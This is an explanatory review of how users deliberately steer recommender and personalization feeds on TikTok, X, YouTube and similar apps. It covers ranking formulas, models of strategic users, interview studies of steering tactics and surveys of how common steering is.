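# How users deliberately steer recommender and personalization systems, and what the models learn from it

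## How personalization systems learn from behaviour, and what counts as gaming them

A personalization system is software that uses a model of each person's past behaviour to choose what that person sees. The main kind is the recommender system, which picks the next video, song, post or product on services such as TikTok, Spotify, X and Amazon. Many users know that the software learns from what they do, and some act differently because of it. A listener may skip a song she likes because she expects that playing it to the end would fill the coming week with similar songs. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, quote a person who avoids giving some songs a thumbs-up for this reason: "I don't want my feed filled with similar artists/videos."

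Steering is any deliberate change of behaviour meant to influence later recommendations, whether it clarifies the person's tastes or hides them. Researchers often call this strategization, while users tend to call it training or gaming the algorithm. When someone skips an item for a reason other than dislike, the service logs the skip but not the reason, so the effect depends on how the software treats skips in general.

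### From behaviour to a ranking

Personalization systems learn from explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a direct statement of preference, such as a rating, a like or a tap on "Not interested". Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a system infers preference: clicks, skips, searches, and dwell time, which is how long a person stays on an item. TikTok's description of its For You feed lists the videos a person has watched, finished, liked or skipped, along with the accounts they follow, their region and their device language. New users have no record of behaviour yet, so TikTok (2023) explains that the ranking starts from the interests they state and adjusts as they use the feed.

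Services rely on implicit feedback largely because people give so little explicit feedback. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *TikTok's Secret Sauce* put the average ratio of hearts to views on TikTok at roughly 5%. The figure is some years old, but if it is roughly right, TikTok gets a watch time but no heart from about 19 views in 20.

Systems combine these signals into a taste profile. In the simplest systems, the profile is a list of the person's reactions. Larger systems compress that list into a row of numbers that a neural network can use. Because one person's record is limited, systems fill the gaps with collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's tastes from the behaviour of people with similar records. On TikTok, for example, if another user has engaged with two of the videos that you engaged with, the system may predict that you will also engage with a third video from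 that user's history.

A toy version with three listeners and four songs shows the arithmetic. Count a full play as +1 and a skip as −1.

| | Song 1 | Song 2 | Song 3 | Song 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | +1 | −1 | not yet heard |
| Ben | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Chloe | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The service measures how alike two listeners are by multiplying their reactions to each song they have both heard and averaging the results. Ana and Ben agree on all three songs they have both heard, which gives a similarity of 1. Ana and Chloe disagree on all three, which gives −1. To predict Ana's reaction to song 4, the service multiplies each other listener's reaction to it by that listener's similarity to Ana, then averages the results: (1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1)) / 2 = 1. This is the highest possible score, so the service plays her song 4.

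Now suppose Ana enjoys song 2 but skips it because she does not want a feed full of songs like it. Her similarity to Ben drops to 1/3, and her similarity to Chloe rises to −1/3. The prediction for song 4 falls from 1 to 1/3, even though Ana has no objection to that song, because Ben likes it and her record now looks less like his.

Real feeds predict many reactions at once and combine them. X, formerly Twitter, published its ranking code with the actual weights in August 2026, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report in the Russian trade press, goes through them. The software first cuts millions of possible posts down to a small set. For each post left, a neural network estimates the probability that this particular viewer will like it, reply to it, linger on it, report it, and so on. The score is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

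score = 0.5 × P(like) + 5 × P(reply) + 20 × P(share by copied link) − 43.2 × P("Not interested") − 234 × P(report) + …

The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. X's engineers added a note to correct some early readers of the code who thought it did. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so a report needs a large weight to count at all.

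In a hypothetical example, a post has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of "Not interested". Counting only those three terms, it scores 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.043, or about 0.057. If the viewer has been tapping "Not interested" on similar posts and the network now predicts a 0.3% chance of that response, the score falls to about −0.03. A rise of 0.2 percentage points in one prediction has pushed the post below zero, even though the viewer never interacted with it. Tapping "Not interested" on one post therefore changes the predictions for others, and how far the effect spreads depends on which items the network groups together, which users can't see.

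The ranking formula also changes over time. By early December 2026, X weighted "Not interested" at −55.72 and a like at 0.708, according to Mick's reading of the public code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The signals in the formula change too. When Twitter first published its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed that it appeared to make no use of predicted implicit actions, such as pausing on a tweet. The 2026 code does predict long views, so a user who learned in 2023 that lingering was harmless would now be relying on outdated information.

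After scoring items, recommender systems make adjustments that have little to do with taste. TikTok swaps out top-ranked videos that are too similar, for instance because they share a sound. X halves the score of each further post by the same author, down to a floor of a quarter, and multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. A feed can therefore become more varied for reasons unrelated to the user's actions, which makes it harder for users to judge whether their steering worked.

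### The exogeneity assumption

In the toy example, the software treated Ana's skip as a fact about Ana and song 2. It relied on the exogeneity assumption, that a person's reaction to an item depends on the person and the item, not on the algorithm that showed it. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) illustrates the assumption with a skipped YouTube video. If the assumption holds, the viewer would have skipped the video whichever algorithm had shown it, so YouTube can attribute the skip to the viewer's taste.

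Designers have good reasons to want this to be true. It lets them count what people did instead of working out why they did it, which is harder. If reactions do not depend on the algorithm, a log collected under last year's ranking can also train next year's, and a company can compare two rankings by seeing which gets more clicks. Without the assumption, both practices become doubtful. As the 2024 paper points out, a new ranking might get more likes because people enjoy it less and are pressing the like button more often to change what it shows them. A platform cannot easily distinguish these likes from likes that express enjoyment, since it sees only the action.

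Some designers also think the problem is small. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) expects users mostly to choose the option they like best, and judges that strategic behaviour by users, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited." It allows for exceptions, such as a user who suspects the service of promoting certain content regardless of the user's interests and tries to stop it. Surveys and experiments can test whether strategic behaviour is as limited as the paper expects.

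Switching to signals that users don't think about helps only temporarily. The 2023 paper describes a hypothetical case in which Facebook notices that people ration their likes and starts using dwell time instead. Once people hear about this and change how they scroll, the company needs another signal, and its users trust it a little less. No type of signal is inherently exogenous, and dwell time satisfies that assumption only as long as users don't suspect that the platform is measuring it.

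### Naive and strategic users

The 2024 paper turns the contrast into a small model. At each step *t* the platform shows an item *Z*, and the user responds with a behaviour *B*, which might be "listen for 50 seconds and press like". The user gets a payoff *U(Z, B)*. A naive user reacts to each item only for what it is worth now:

naive: choose the *B* that makes *U(Z, B)* as large as possible.

A strategic user chooses present actions partly for their expected effect on future recommendations. She has a belief *A* about how the algorithm turns her history into the next item, and she expects *T* rounds with it. She picks a policy, that is, a rule for responding to whatever comes up, with the whole run in view:

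strategic: choose the policy that makes the expected value of *U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)* as large as possible, given *A*.

When *T* = 1, the sum has a single term. The platform picks *Z₁* before the user acts, so her best policy is the naive rule of choosing the behaviour with the highest immediate payoff. The two also coincide over a longer run if she believes that the algorithm ignores her behaviour, because she can then maximize each term separately.

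Cen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cat video. If we invent some values, watching a cat video might be worth 0.5 to a user, watching anything else 0.8, and skipping nothing. She believes that if she watches the cat video in front of her, every later item will be a cat video, and that if she skips it, none will be. Over *T* rounds, watching it gives her a total of 0.5 × *T*, and skipping it gives her 0.8 × (*T* − 1). Although her taste for cat videos stays the same, she should watch if there are two rounds (1.0 against 0.8) but skip if there are three (1.5 against 1.6), and the advantage of skipping grows with each additional round.

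If she instead thinks the service learns only from likes, she can watch the cat video without liking it and get both the 0.5 now and the 0.8s afterwards. Two people with identical tastes can therefore leave quite different records because they believe different things about the software. The definition of a strategic user refers only to what the user believes, so a user can be strategic even if her beliefs are wrong and her steering achieves nothing.

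The naive rule contains neither *A* nor *T*, which is another way of stating exogeneity, while the strategic rule contains both. Researchers can test for this difference, and Cen and colleagues based a music-player experiment on it. The model is deliberately simple and fixes the user's belief for the whole run, although real people revise theirs. In its basic form, it also assigns value only to single items, so it has no term for a user's liking for variety.

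Pressing like or dislike may add nothing to the enjoyment of a song. A purely naive listener would then have no reason to press either button, so anyone who presses one to get better songs is already a strategic user under this definition. Steering therefore includes a great deal of honest, cooperative behaviour, and only some steering is "gaming".

### Clarifying tastes and hiding them

Steering can bring a user's profile closer to what they want or move it further away. One respondent in the 2024 survey clicks away quickly from uninteresting posts so that the system won't mistake lingering for interest. This exaggerates a real dislike, so a model that treats the signal as sincere will represent the person's tastes more accurately. The quick exit is an example of intentional implicit feedback, which means clicks, skips, searches or watch time that a user produces on purpose as a signal.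 One YouTube user instead distorts their profile by liking videos they dislike, disliking videos they like, and leaving videos playing in an empty room, then goes to their subscriptions for what they actually want to watch. Others hide their activity from their profile by using a private browsing window or a second account.

Many cases fall between these. Another respondent hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up because they love the band and punk, and wanted more of both. The rating was wrong about the song but accurate about what to play next. Ana's skip is similarly wrong about song 2 but right about how much of that kind of music she wants next week. Whether such a signal corrupts the data depends on what the service uses it for. A model that only has to fill Ana's queue may do better with it, but one that uses her record to estimate whether people like Ana enjoy song 2 will do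 worse.

### What steering is not

Behaviour can also fail to reflect taste for several other reasons. Creators time or title their posts to reach more people, whereas a steering user tries to change what she herself receives. Attackers use fake accounts or organized mass reporting to promote or bury an item for other people. Antipov explains that X discounts some of this by counting a negative reaction towards ranking only if the post had appeared in that person's home feed. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* mentions that an ordinary user with one account may also give false answers to help or harm a provider, so the line between steering and attacking is not perfectly sharp.

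Tastes can also change through exposure. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models an algorithm built on the assumption that preferences are fixed, even though its recommendations gradually shift them. Nobody intends that shift. When users steer a system, they deliberately change their behaviour, but their tastes can stay the same.

Inconsistent preferences are the easiest to confuse with steering, because in both cases a click doesn't show what the person wants. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest who emptied it was hoping somebody would take it away. The paper's model splits a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and treats system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. After each item,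 system 2 still has something to gain from the session with probability *q*. The item appeals to system 1 with probability *p*, and then the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything.

With *q* = 0.9, system 2 wants ten items on average. Once system 2 has had enough, the user keeps going until an item fails to hook system 1, which adds an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) items. That is one extra item if *p* is 0.5 and nine if *p* is 0.9. A platform that raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 by making its content more compulsive could therefore lengthen the average session from eleven items to nineteen, provided the user still finds the visit worthwhile overall. She would get no benefit from the additional eight items.

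This user clicks on impulse, and would do the same if she believed that no algorithm was recording her. A strategic user holds back a click she would enjoy because of how it would affect her later recommendations. The same person can do both. For example, someone who knows her own weakness for junk videos may refuse to open one so that the feed will not offer her more, or keep a separate account for them. Her inconsistency is then her motive for steering the feed, but the log looks the same as it would if she found junk videos dull.

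## What interviews and ethnographies show people doing

Researchers have asked people why they skip, search and click as they do, mostly in interview studies with 15 to 34 participants each, and mostly with young adults who use short-video apps. These studies are good at uncovering the range of tactics people try and their reasons for trying them. They can't measure how common steering is, which requires surveys, or whether a tactic works, because interviewees can only report their impressions.

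### A catalogue of tactics

The most detailed catalogue of how users steer recommenders comes from Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*. Between December 2022 and April 2023 they interviewed 34 users of Chinese apps, 25 of them aged 18 to 25. Twenty-nine used Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which plays one video after another. Twenty-four used Xiaohongshu (RedNote), which shows a page of posts to choose from.

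Li and colleagues found that the usual division between explicit and implicit feedback didn't fit the participants' answers, because participants often clicked and skipped on purpose. They therefore split implicit feedback by intention, and counted six explicit behaviours, nine intentional implicit ones, and thirteen unintentional implicit ones, such as sharing a post or reading the comments. The table lists ten of the fifteen deliberate tactics.

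| Tactic | Type of feedback | Participants who mentioned it (of 34) | Belief behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "Not interested" | Explicit | 21 | The app will show fewer posts like this one, perhaps only after several taps |
| Ignore a post or swipe past it | Intentional implicit | 20 | The app learns from what a person passes over |
| Start a new search | Intentional implicit | 19 | A search updates the user's profile and brings in related posts |
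| Click a post on purpose | Intentional implicit | 14 | Clicks bring more of the same |
| Stop using the app or switch to another | Intentional implicit | 12 | A break lets the recommendations "cool down" |
| Linger on a post or watch it to the end | Intentional implicit | 4 | Long viewing counts as strong interest |
| Use or follow a hashtag | Explicit | 4 | Posts with that tag will appear in the feed |
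| Turn off personalization | Explicit | 3 | The app will stop learning the user's tastes |
| Follow an account | Intentional implicit | 2 | The feed favours followed accounts and similar material |
| Talk loudly about a topic near the phone | Intentional implicit | 1 | The app is listening |

The other five are reporting a post or user (three people), choosing topics from a list (three), blocking a user (two), liking a post (two) and refreshing the feed (two).

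The numbers count participants who mentioned a tactic in a conversation of 40 to 60 minutes, so they are a poor guide to how often people use it. Only two participants described liking posts to shape their feed, but others may do it occasionally and not think it worth mentioning. However, some participants were referred by earlier ones, and the interviewers asked specifically about strategies for managing what the app showed. Both probably made deliberate tactics look more common than they are.

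The same action can also be an attempt to steer the feed on one occasion and not on another. One participant searched for exam centres because she needed one, and the app began showing her posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious. At other times she searched only to change her feed. Likes are just as ambiguous. A TikTok user interviewed for *AI agency vs. human agency* (Kang and Lou, 2022) said she presses like on videos she wants to find again, which are "not necessarily videos that I love".

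### Matching the tactic to the goal

Li and colleagues counted 198 links that participants made between a behaviour and a purpose, counting each combination at most once per person. Shaping the feed was the purpose in 31 of the 35 links involving explicit feedback (89%) and 44 of the 58 involving intentional implicit feedback (76%). The second figure partly reflects the category's definition, because intentional implicit feedback is by definition meant to influence recommendations.

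Participants used different kinds of feedback for different goals. Twenty-three wanted more relevant posts, 18 wanted more variety, 11 wanted to get rid of ads or offensive material, and two wanted privacy. Those seeking variety relied on intentional implicit feedback in 24 of 29 links, mainly by searching for something new. Those removing unpleasant content used explicit feedback in 10 of 12 links. For relevance, the split was fairly even, at 18 to 14.

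One likely reason is that a "Not interested" button can only reject something already on the screen. Someone who is bored with the whole feed has no single post to reject, but she can search for a subject the feed has never shown her. One participant described starting "a novel search to override the overwhelming content". But another used the button, marking many similar posts as "Not interested" in the hope that more niche material would replace them.

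People also choose between a strong signal and a mild one. A participant who had never searched for the film *The Wandering Earth* guessed that the app was testing it on her because it was popular. She swiped it away and kept the "Not interested" button for things she "deeply detested". Another participant swiped past posts instead of using the button because she believed that if many people marked a post as uninteresting, it might not reach those who needed it.

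### From a belief to a tactic

Each of these tactics depends on a folk theory, which is a user's informal belief about how an algorithm works. Eslami and colleagues described such beliefs among Facebook users in *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), and later researchers have found similar ones on other services. One of the most common, the theory of personal engagement, is that the more you interact with a kind of content, the more of it you will see. Many of the 24 Californian students interviewed for *The Algorithmic Crystal* (Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2022) explained TikTok this way.

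People often base their tactics directly on what they believe the system tracks. A 22-year-old in Kang and Lou's study thought that TikTok draws conclusions from how quickly people leave a video, so when one bored her, she would swipe away faster than usual, "because I want TikTok to know that I don't like this kind of content."

More elaborate theories produce more elaborate behaviour. One of Li and colleagues' participants believed that the app responds to "Not interested" by cutting a topic slightly, waiting to see whether the user notices, and then cutting it further. If so, one tap achieves little but persistence eventually works, so she recommended repeating the signal. The participant who talked loudly near the phone believed, as many others did, that apps eavesdrop on conversations, but tried to make use of this while the others treated it as a privacy problem.

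People pick up these theories from each other as well as from their own feeds. Data & Society's *Strategic Knowledge* describes teenagers who pool guesses about TikTok's algorithm and debate its incentives, but rarely ask about the people who build and run it. People can also learn from posting. One participant who used Chinese apps noticed that certain tags got her posts more views, then searched for those tags to improve what she was shown.

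Experience can also weaken a user's folk theory. DeVito (2021) argued that earlier research on ordinary users had covered only how they first form a theory, and that little was known about how they repeatedly revise it as platforms change. Li and colleagues' interviews contain some examples. One woman had searched so often for the anime *Haikyuu!!* that her feed filled with its merchandise. When she moved on to another series and searched for that, the *Haikyuu!!* posts kept coming. Searching had seemed to work well for adding an interest, but much less well for replacing one. Another participant used "Not interested" less after concluding that it removed close matches but left loosely related posts in place.

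Interviewers can also suggest a theory to participants by asking about it. If a researcher asks whether watch time affects recommendations, someone who has never considered the question may well say yes. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) addressed this by dividing each interview into phases. Participants first answered a questionnaire, then talked freely about what they thought influenced their recommendations. The interviewers suggested possible factors only after that, so they could separate the beliefs people volunteered from those they only accepted when prompted. The study's middle-aged participants are also a useful exception in a field that usually interviews people in their early twenties.

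### Searches, breaks and separate accounts

Some tactics target the whole profile. Several of Li and colleagues' participants searched for unfamiliar topics, or clicked on search suggestions unrelated to their interests, to escape what they called an "information cocoon", a feed that only repeats a person's existing interests. On a smaller scale, another participant spent more time on videos about snowboarding, his new interest, because the app had already registered that he liked badminton.

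Taking a break needs no action inside the app. After one man watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, his feed filled with AI videos. He stopped using the app for a while and saw fewer of them when he came back. He could not know whether they would have faded anyway if he had stayed. Leaving may not always be a signal, either. Some people leave because they have given up, as one of Lee and colleagues' students was starting to do with Instagram. Its Explore page kept showing her Disney posts from a phase she had outgrown, no matter what else she liked, so she was using it "even less and less".

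Users can also start over with a new account. One participant in Kang and Lou's study was on her third TikTok account before she considered the algorithm properly trained. The first two feeds had not interested her. She credited her training, and she may be right, but someone who starts three feeds and keeps the best one would probably end up with a better feed even if the training had no effect.

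Some of Cen and colleagues' respondents used private browsing windows or second accounts. Both tactics rest on the belief that the service builds a separate profile for each account, so activity outside an account won't affect its profile. Private browsing mostly just withholds information, while a second account can also develop a useful feed of its own.

The three participants in Li and colleagues' study who used the official setting to turn off personalization all turned it back on. They had wanted privacy or hoped to avoid becoming addicted, but they found the unpersonalized feed much duller. One came to appreciate how much time the recommendations saved him when he was looking for something specific.

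Participants disagreed about how well their steering worked. Some saw obvious changes after a search, while others saw slow changes or none. Interviews cannot measure how much influence users have over TikTok's feed, but Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) have since tried to measure it in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*.

### Identity and belonging

For *How to Tame "Your" Algorithm* (2022), Simpson, Hamann and Semaan interviewed 16 LGBTQ+ TikTok users in 2020. They analysed the interviews with domestication theory, which describes how people fit a new technology into their routines until it feels like their own. The participants enjoyed TikTok but never completed this process, because they never felt fully in control of how the app represented them.

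CU Boulder's *CMCI researchers dive into 'dual experience' of LGBTQ users on TikTok* reports that participants worried that a single stray click, or a few seconds too long on the wrong video, would transform their feed. Simpson said that people "have to be constantly vigilant". People steer this way mostly by holding back, such as by skipping a video that looks interesting. When this works, they see no change, so they get little evidence that their caution was necessary.

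Even successful steering can bring people only part of what they want. An Indigenous participant followed Indigenous creators and enjoyed their videos, but the algorithm then also showed her people appropriating her culture. A Black college student reached the gay part of TikTok and found that it was mostly white. In both cases the app seems to have picked up the subject but not what mattered to the user about it. Simpson and Semaan (2021) likewise found in *For You, or For"You"?* that the feed both affirmed and violated LGBTQ+ users' identities, and that people had developed their own practices in response.

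The pattern extends beyond LGBTQ+ users. *We’re not all construction workers* (2024) drew on interviews with 19 Latinx TikTok users, who also responded to images, and on a survey of 59 people. The Latinx users actively built feeds that reflected their identity positively, but violent or stereotyped videos kept appearing.

In interviews held over Zoom between February and May 2021, Lee and colleagues found that students steered for different reasons. Some thought the algorithm had misjudged them or was biased. A white participant noticed that she was seeing mostly white people on TikTok, and during the Black Lives Matter protests she began liking videos by Black creators to change this. A few others thought the algorithm had inferred their tastes correctly but disliked those tastes, such as an appetite for snack-food videos that they considered unhealthy, much like Kleinberg and colleagues'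 party guest with the potato chips. Better predictions of what students would watch might solve the first group's problem but could make the second group's worse.

Some users also steer the algorithm to help people it seems to be hiding. For *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* (2021), Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues interviewed 15 TikTok users in the United States. The users believed that TikTok suppresses content connected with some social identities, including those based on race, body size, disability, class and LGBTQ identity. The researchers named this belief the Identity Strainer Theory because users pictured the algorithm as a strainer that lets some identities through and holds others back.

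Participants resisted individually and collectively by following creators from groups they thought TikTok was suppressing and sharing those creators' videos. They did this both to align their own feeds with their identities and to make those creators more visible in other people's feeds. The interviews are good evidence that participants held this belief and acted on it, but users who see only their own feeds can't easily tell whether TikTok was in fact suppressing these groups.

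### Steering on other people's behalf

Bazan Royuela (2025), in *Algorithmic Interaction Ritual Chains on TikTok*, explored this motive further in an ethnography at Lund University. He worked with 20 people aged 18 to 29 living around Malmö and Copenhagen. Because interviews rely on people's own accounts, he also had participants scroll through their feeds with him, observed TikTok himself and kept notes on his own use.

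One of them, a 22-year-old he calls Ingrid, used TikTok to follow the war in Gaza, which she estimated made up about 40% of her feed at one point. She believed that TikTok shows a video to more people when viewers engage with it, so she saved videos about Palestine into collections and sometimes left a video playing while she did something else. She called this boosting the algorithm. It gave her the feeling of "being a part of something bigger", which was rewarding whether or not the videos reached anyone new.

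Bazan Royuela's account of boosting relies largely on this one participant and on public videos he found himself. The videos do show that she hadn't invented the tactic. Activists taught one another how to make Palestinian content more visible, and viewers asked in the comments whether replaying a video counts, or whether playing it at double speed does. The people giving instructions were guessing too, even when they sounded precise. One person claimed that videos go viral for only two weeks, so supporters had to keep engaging throughout that time.

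In related appeals, users ask for financial help. *Taking back and giving back on TikTok* (Maris, Caplan and Thach, 2025) analyses 192 videos, with their comments, in which creators and viewers try to direct the value they generate on the app towards particular people and causes, a practice the paper calls algorithmic mutual aid. Bazan Royuela came across similar examples, including a man on dialysis who asked viewers to watch his video for 60 seconds to help pay his medical bills.

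This is a borderline case of steering, because Ingrid's own feed already had plenty of these videos and she mainly wanted to change what others saw. Her motive differed from that of the YouTube user who left videos playing in an empty room, but both left the same kind of misleading watch time in the log.

### People who leave the feed alone

All 25 of Kang and Lou's participants, who lived in Singapore and were aged 21 to 26, relied heavily on TikTok's For You page. They liked how well it suited them and how little effort it took. One said it was more intuitive to "just, you know, keep scrolling". Several of them also trained the algorithm, including the woman with three accounts. A person can trust the feed and still steer it, for example by intervening a few times and then leaving it alone for weeks.

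Ordinary use was also the largest category in Li and colleagues' count. Unintentional implicit feedback made up 105 of the 198 links, and only five of those were related to shaping the feed. Most of the rest came from people who were watching, sharing or looking something up for its own sake. Some participants knew they could edit their chosen topics but saw no need to, and others had never noticed the setting.

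Many of the students in Lee and colleagues' study thought the algorithm would learn who they were if they just watched what they liked. This is also a folk theory, but it implies that users should behave naturally. Someone who holds it may know as much about the software as someone who rations her likes, but has more trust in its inferences.

Others hold back because they doubt they could change anything. A 30-year-old in the same study said that "the thing that we cannot control is definitely the AI". Some people were similarly resigned about privacy. Many of Li and colleagues' participants disliked the idea of apps monitoring them, but only two did anything about it, and one of them said she didn't know whether turning off personalization had "really worked". A woman in Singapore told Kang and Lou that she didn't really care what TikTok collected, because she assumed every platform was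 stealing her data anyway.

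## How many people say they do it

In surveys, anywhere from about a third to 94% of people say they try to influence their feeds. The figures differ mostly because the researchers counted different behaviours and asked different groups of people. Two small academic surveys come closest to covering the behaviour that interviewees described, while the larger surveys mostly cover following, muting and settings.

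### TikTok users on Mechanical Turk

For *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023), Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata surveyed American TikTok users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks. They collected 118 responses in December 2022 and January 2023 and analysed the 100 complete ones. They call this a "large-scale online survey" in the abstract, but 100 people is a small sample for estimating a percentage.

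The researchers asked respondents what they do to curate their TikTok feed and let them answer in their own words. About 60% described at least one action. Twenty-one percent said they made sure to watch what they wanted more of, and 17% said they used explicit feedback such as likes and follows. Others watched less of what they didn't want, or watched things they disliked so that TikTok wouldn't rule out the whole category. One respondent finishes videos from the "correct" categories even when they are uninteresting, and skips videos from the wrong ones. Another likes animal videos and comedy for a while when the feed gets too dark.

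In response to an earlier question, people said what they would do differently if TikTok had a private mode that kept no record of what they watched. Ten said they would watch content they now avoid being associated with, such as embarrassing videos. Nine would watch things they now avoid so as not to clog their feed, and nine would explore more. Another 45 would change nothing and gave no particular reason, and 14 would change nothing because they didn't want to lose personalization. Eight gave other answers.

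Asking people what they would watch if watching had no consequences is a good way to find those who steer by holding back. Only the nine who worry about clogging their feed clearly fit the definition of a strategic user. The nine explorers may fit it too, if they avoid new topics now because of what the service would then recommend. The ten who avoid embarrassing videos may just want no record of them, which would be a reason to hold back even on a service without personalization.

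Haupt and colleagues also gave respondents four puzzles. In one, a person who wants more sports in their feed must choose between a beard-cutting tutorial, a song performed in a historic venue and a make-up tutorial. Most chose the beard-cutting tutorial. To see less make-up, most chose American football in one puzzle and weightlifting in another. More than half based their explanations on which content is traditionally for men or for women. The answers show that people can reason about how a recommender might link topics when given a goal, but the puzzles did not measure how many people do this in everyday use.

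### "Talking" to the algorithm

Right after their music-player experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants an open question about whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. The examples they offered were giving a song a thumbs-up just to get similar songs and avoiding an advertisement for fear of getting many more like it.

The researchers found that 47% of participants clearly strategized, 28% did not, and 25% gave unclear answers. They counted an answer as strategic only if it clearly fitted the definition of a strategic user, a stricter test than most surveys use.

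However, the researchers used ChatGPT to label the answers, averaging the results of ten separate sessions. The standard deviation on the 47% was 19 points, so a single session could easily have produced 30% or 65% from the same answers. If the sessions erred independently, averaging would reduce the uncertainty to about 6 points (19/√10). It would not correct a mistake that every session shared, such as reading a vague "yes, sometimes" as clear evidence of strategy.

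The researchers then read the answers themselves and found five recurring motives:

- **Avoiding being pigeonholed.** One participant had played music they didn't like to throw an algorithm off.
- **Helping the algorithm.** Another leaves a playlist from one genre running for a day or two to attract similar songs.
- **Protecting an account.** Several people worried about accidental signals, for instance when a friend with different tastes searches for music on their phone.
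- **Browsing privately.** One person looks up embarrassing things only in incognito mode, to avoid related advertisements.
- **Using tracking to their advantage.** One participant googles a product they are interested in because they expect advertisements for it to appear soon afterwards.

Private browsing is a method, and people can use it for several of the other reasons. The researchers didn't count how many people had each motive, and they warn that their participants may not represent the general population.

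### Larger surveys

Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works* reports the lowest figure, from a mid-2018 survey in which around a third of American Facebook users said they had tried to influence what appeared in their news feed. Younger users were more likely to have tried, at 46% of those under 50, 28% of those aged 50 to 64 and 19% of those 65 and over. Half of those who thought users had a lot of control had tried, compared with 24% of those who thought users had none. Belief in control may encourage people to try, but people may also come to believe in it after trying and seeing a change.

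Pew then showed a list of five steps to the people who had tried to influence their Facebook feed. Depending on the step, 70% to 81% of them had taken it, and 39% had taken all five. Seventy percent had liked, shared or commented on certain types of content for this purpose, which works out to roughly a quarter of all Facebook users.

The 2023 Digital News Report from Oxford's Reuters Institute found higher figures for news. Around 65% of people under 35 and 55% of older people had tried to influence which stories they saw by following or unfollowing, muting or blocking, or changing other settings. Most wanted their feeds to be more reliable, less toxic or more diverse, and fewer wanted them to be more fun.

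Those percentages may hide differences between countries. *People don't want robots picking their headlines* (Nieman Lab, 2023), by two of the institute's researchers, reports that 910 people in the UK and 1,205 in the United States said they had tried to change what news they saw. Each national sample had about 2,100 people, so the shares are roughly 43% and 58%. The British share is lower than the published figure for either age group. Either British people do this less than others, or the published percentages leave out some respondents, such as those who don't get news from platforms.

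Cybersmile's *Forced Feed* (2026) reports the most recent representative survey, in which the polling company Censuswide questioned 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over in October 2025. Half had acted to change their algorithm after seeing content that was harmful or that they didn't want. Only 36% felt in control of their algorithm, and 65% wanted more control. Cybersmile is an online-safety charity that was campaigning on this issue. Its report gives daily social media use as 53% in one place and 58% in another, so small differences in its figures don't mean much.

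Its respondents also knew many ways to steer. For instance, 73% knew that they could change their algorithm by watching or interacting more with certain types of content. The published percentages cover only awareness, so they don't show how many respondents used these tactics.

The highest figures come from the marketing industry. Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat* reports a survey of 2,000 regular social media users in the UK and the United States by MTM, a consultancy owned by the marketing company Brave Bison. The survey found that 94% had acted to manage their feeds, and that 88% had used "training" behaviours such as manipulating their engagement, searching for topics to trigger recommendations, or managing several accounts. Fewer said that they direct the algorithm: 70% of Generation Z, 64% of Millennials, and 47% of Generation X and Baby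 Boomers.

Some surveys can't provide a prevalence figure. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected 2,757 survey responses from YouTube users between December 2021 and April 2022. According to Mozilla's account of its method, the survey opened with the instruction "Think about a time you took steps to curate or control your YouTube recommendations". Everyone who answered had also chosen to install a browser extension for reporting regrettable videos, so a high rate of steering among them would be weak evidence of how common it is among YouTube users in general.

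The answers are most useful as a list of tactics. Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’* reports that 78.3% of those who had taken steps to steer their recommendations mentioned YouTube's own feedback tools or settings. It also counts 224 mentions of deliberately avoiding or ignoring videos, 184 of using the search bar, 73 of creating a new account for certain videos and 43 of private browsing. Some people avoided videos they wanted to watch, including one who feared that a single click would bring politically extreme recommendations.

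### What each survey counted

The wording explains much of the spread.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US Facebook users, 2018 | Had tried to influence the content of their news feed | About 33% |
| Cen and colleagues | Participants in a music experiment | Described expecting an effect on recommendations and acting on it | 47%, with 25% unclear |
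| Cybersmile | UK population aged 16 and over, 2025 | Had acted to change the algorithm after harmful or unwanted content | 50% |
| Haupt and colleagues | 100 US TikTok users, 2022–23 | Described something they do to curate their feed | About 60% |
| Reuters Institute | People surveyed about online news, 2023 | Had tried to influence story selection by following, muting or changing settings | 65% under 35, 55% older |
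| Decision Marketing on MTM | Regular social media users, UK and US | Had taken any action to manage what the feed shows | 94% |

People can take some of these actions without thinking about a learning system. Someone who mutes a loud relative wants to stop seeing that relative's posts, and the mute button does this directly. She may not know that the system could also use the mute to make predictions about similar accounts. The Reuters Institute counts her as having influenced story selection if the relative posts news, and MTM's broadest figure would include her too, but she might not meet Cen and colleagues' definition.

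Other wordings leave out some kinds of steering. Cybersmile's question covers only reactions to harmful or unwanted content, so someone who presses "like" on jazz videos just to get more jazz could truthfully answer no. The Reuters Institute's description doesn't include skips or searches, which were among the most common tactics in Li and colleagues' interviews.

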